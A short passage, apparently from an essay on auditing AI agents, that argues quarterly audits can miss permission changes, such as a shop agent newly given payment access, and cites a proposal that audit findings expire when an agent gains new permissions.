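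An agent's permissions can change overnight, so the audit has to keep up with them. Desai describes a new service from an American accountants' body and an AI insurance company that combines a conventional review of controls with technical tests of agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly testing is much better than a single test before launch, but if the shop gave its agent access to the payment system the day after a test, the agent could issue refunds for three months before anyone tested it again. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire as soon as the assumptions behind them stop being true. For an agent, it would be sensible for findings to expire when it gets a new permission.
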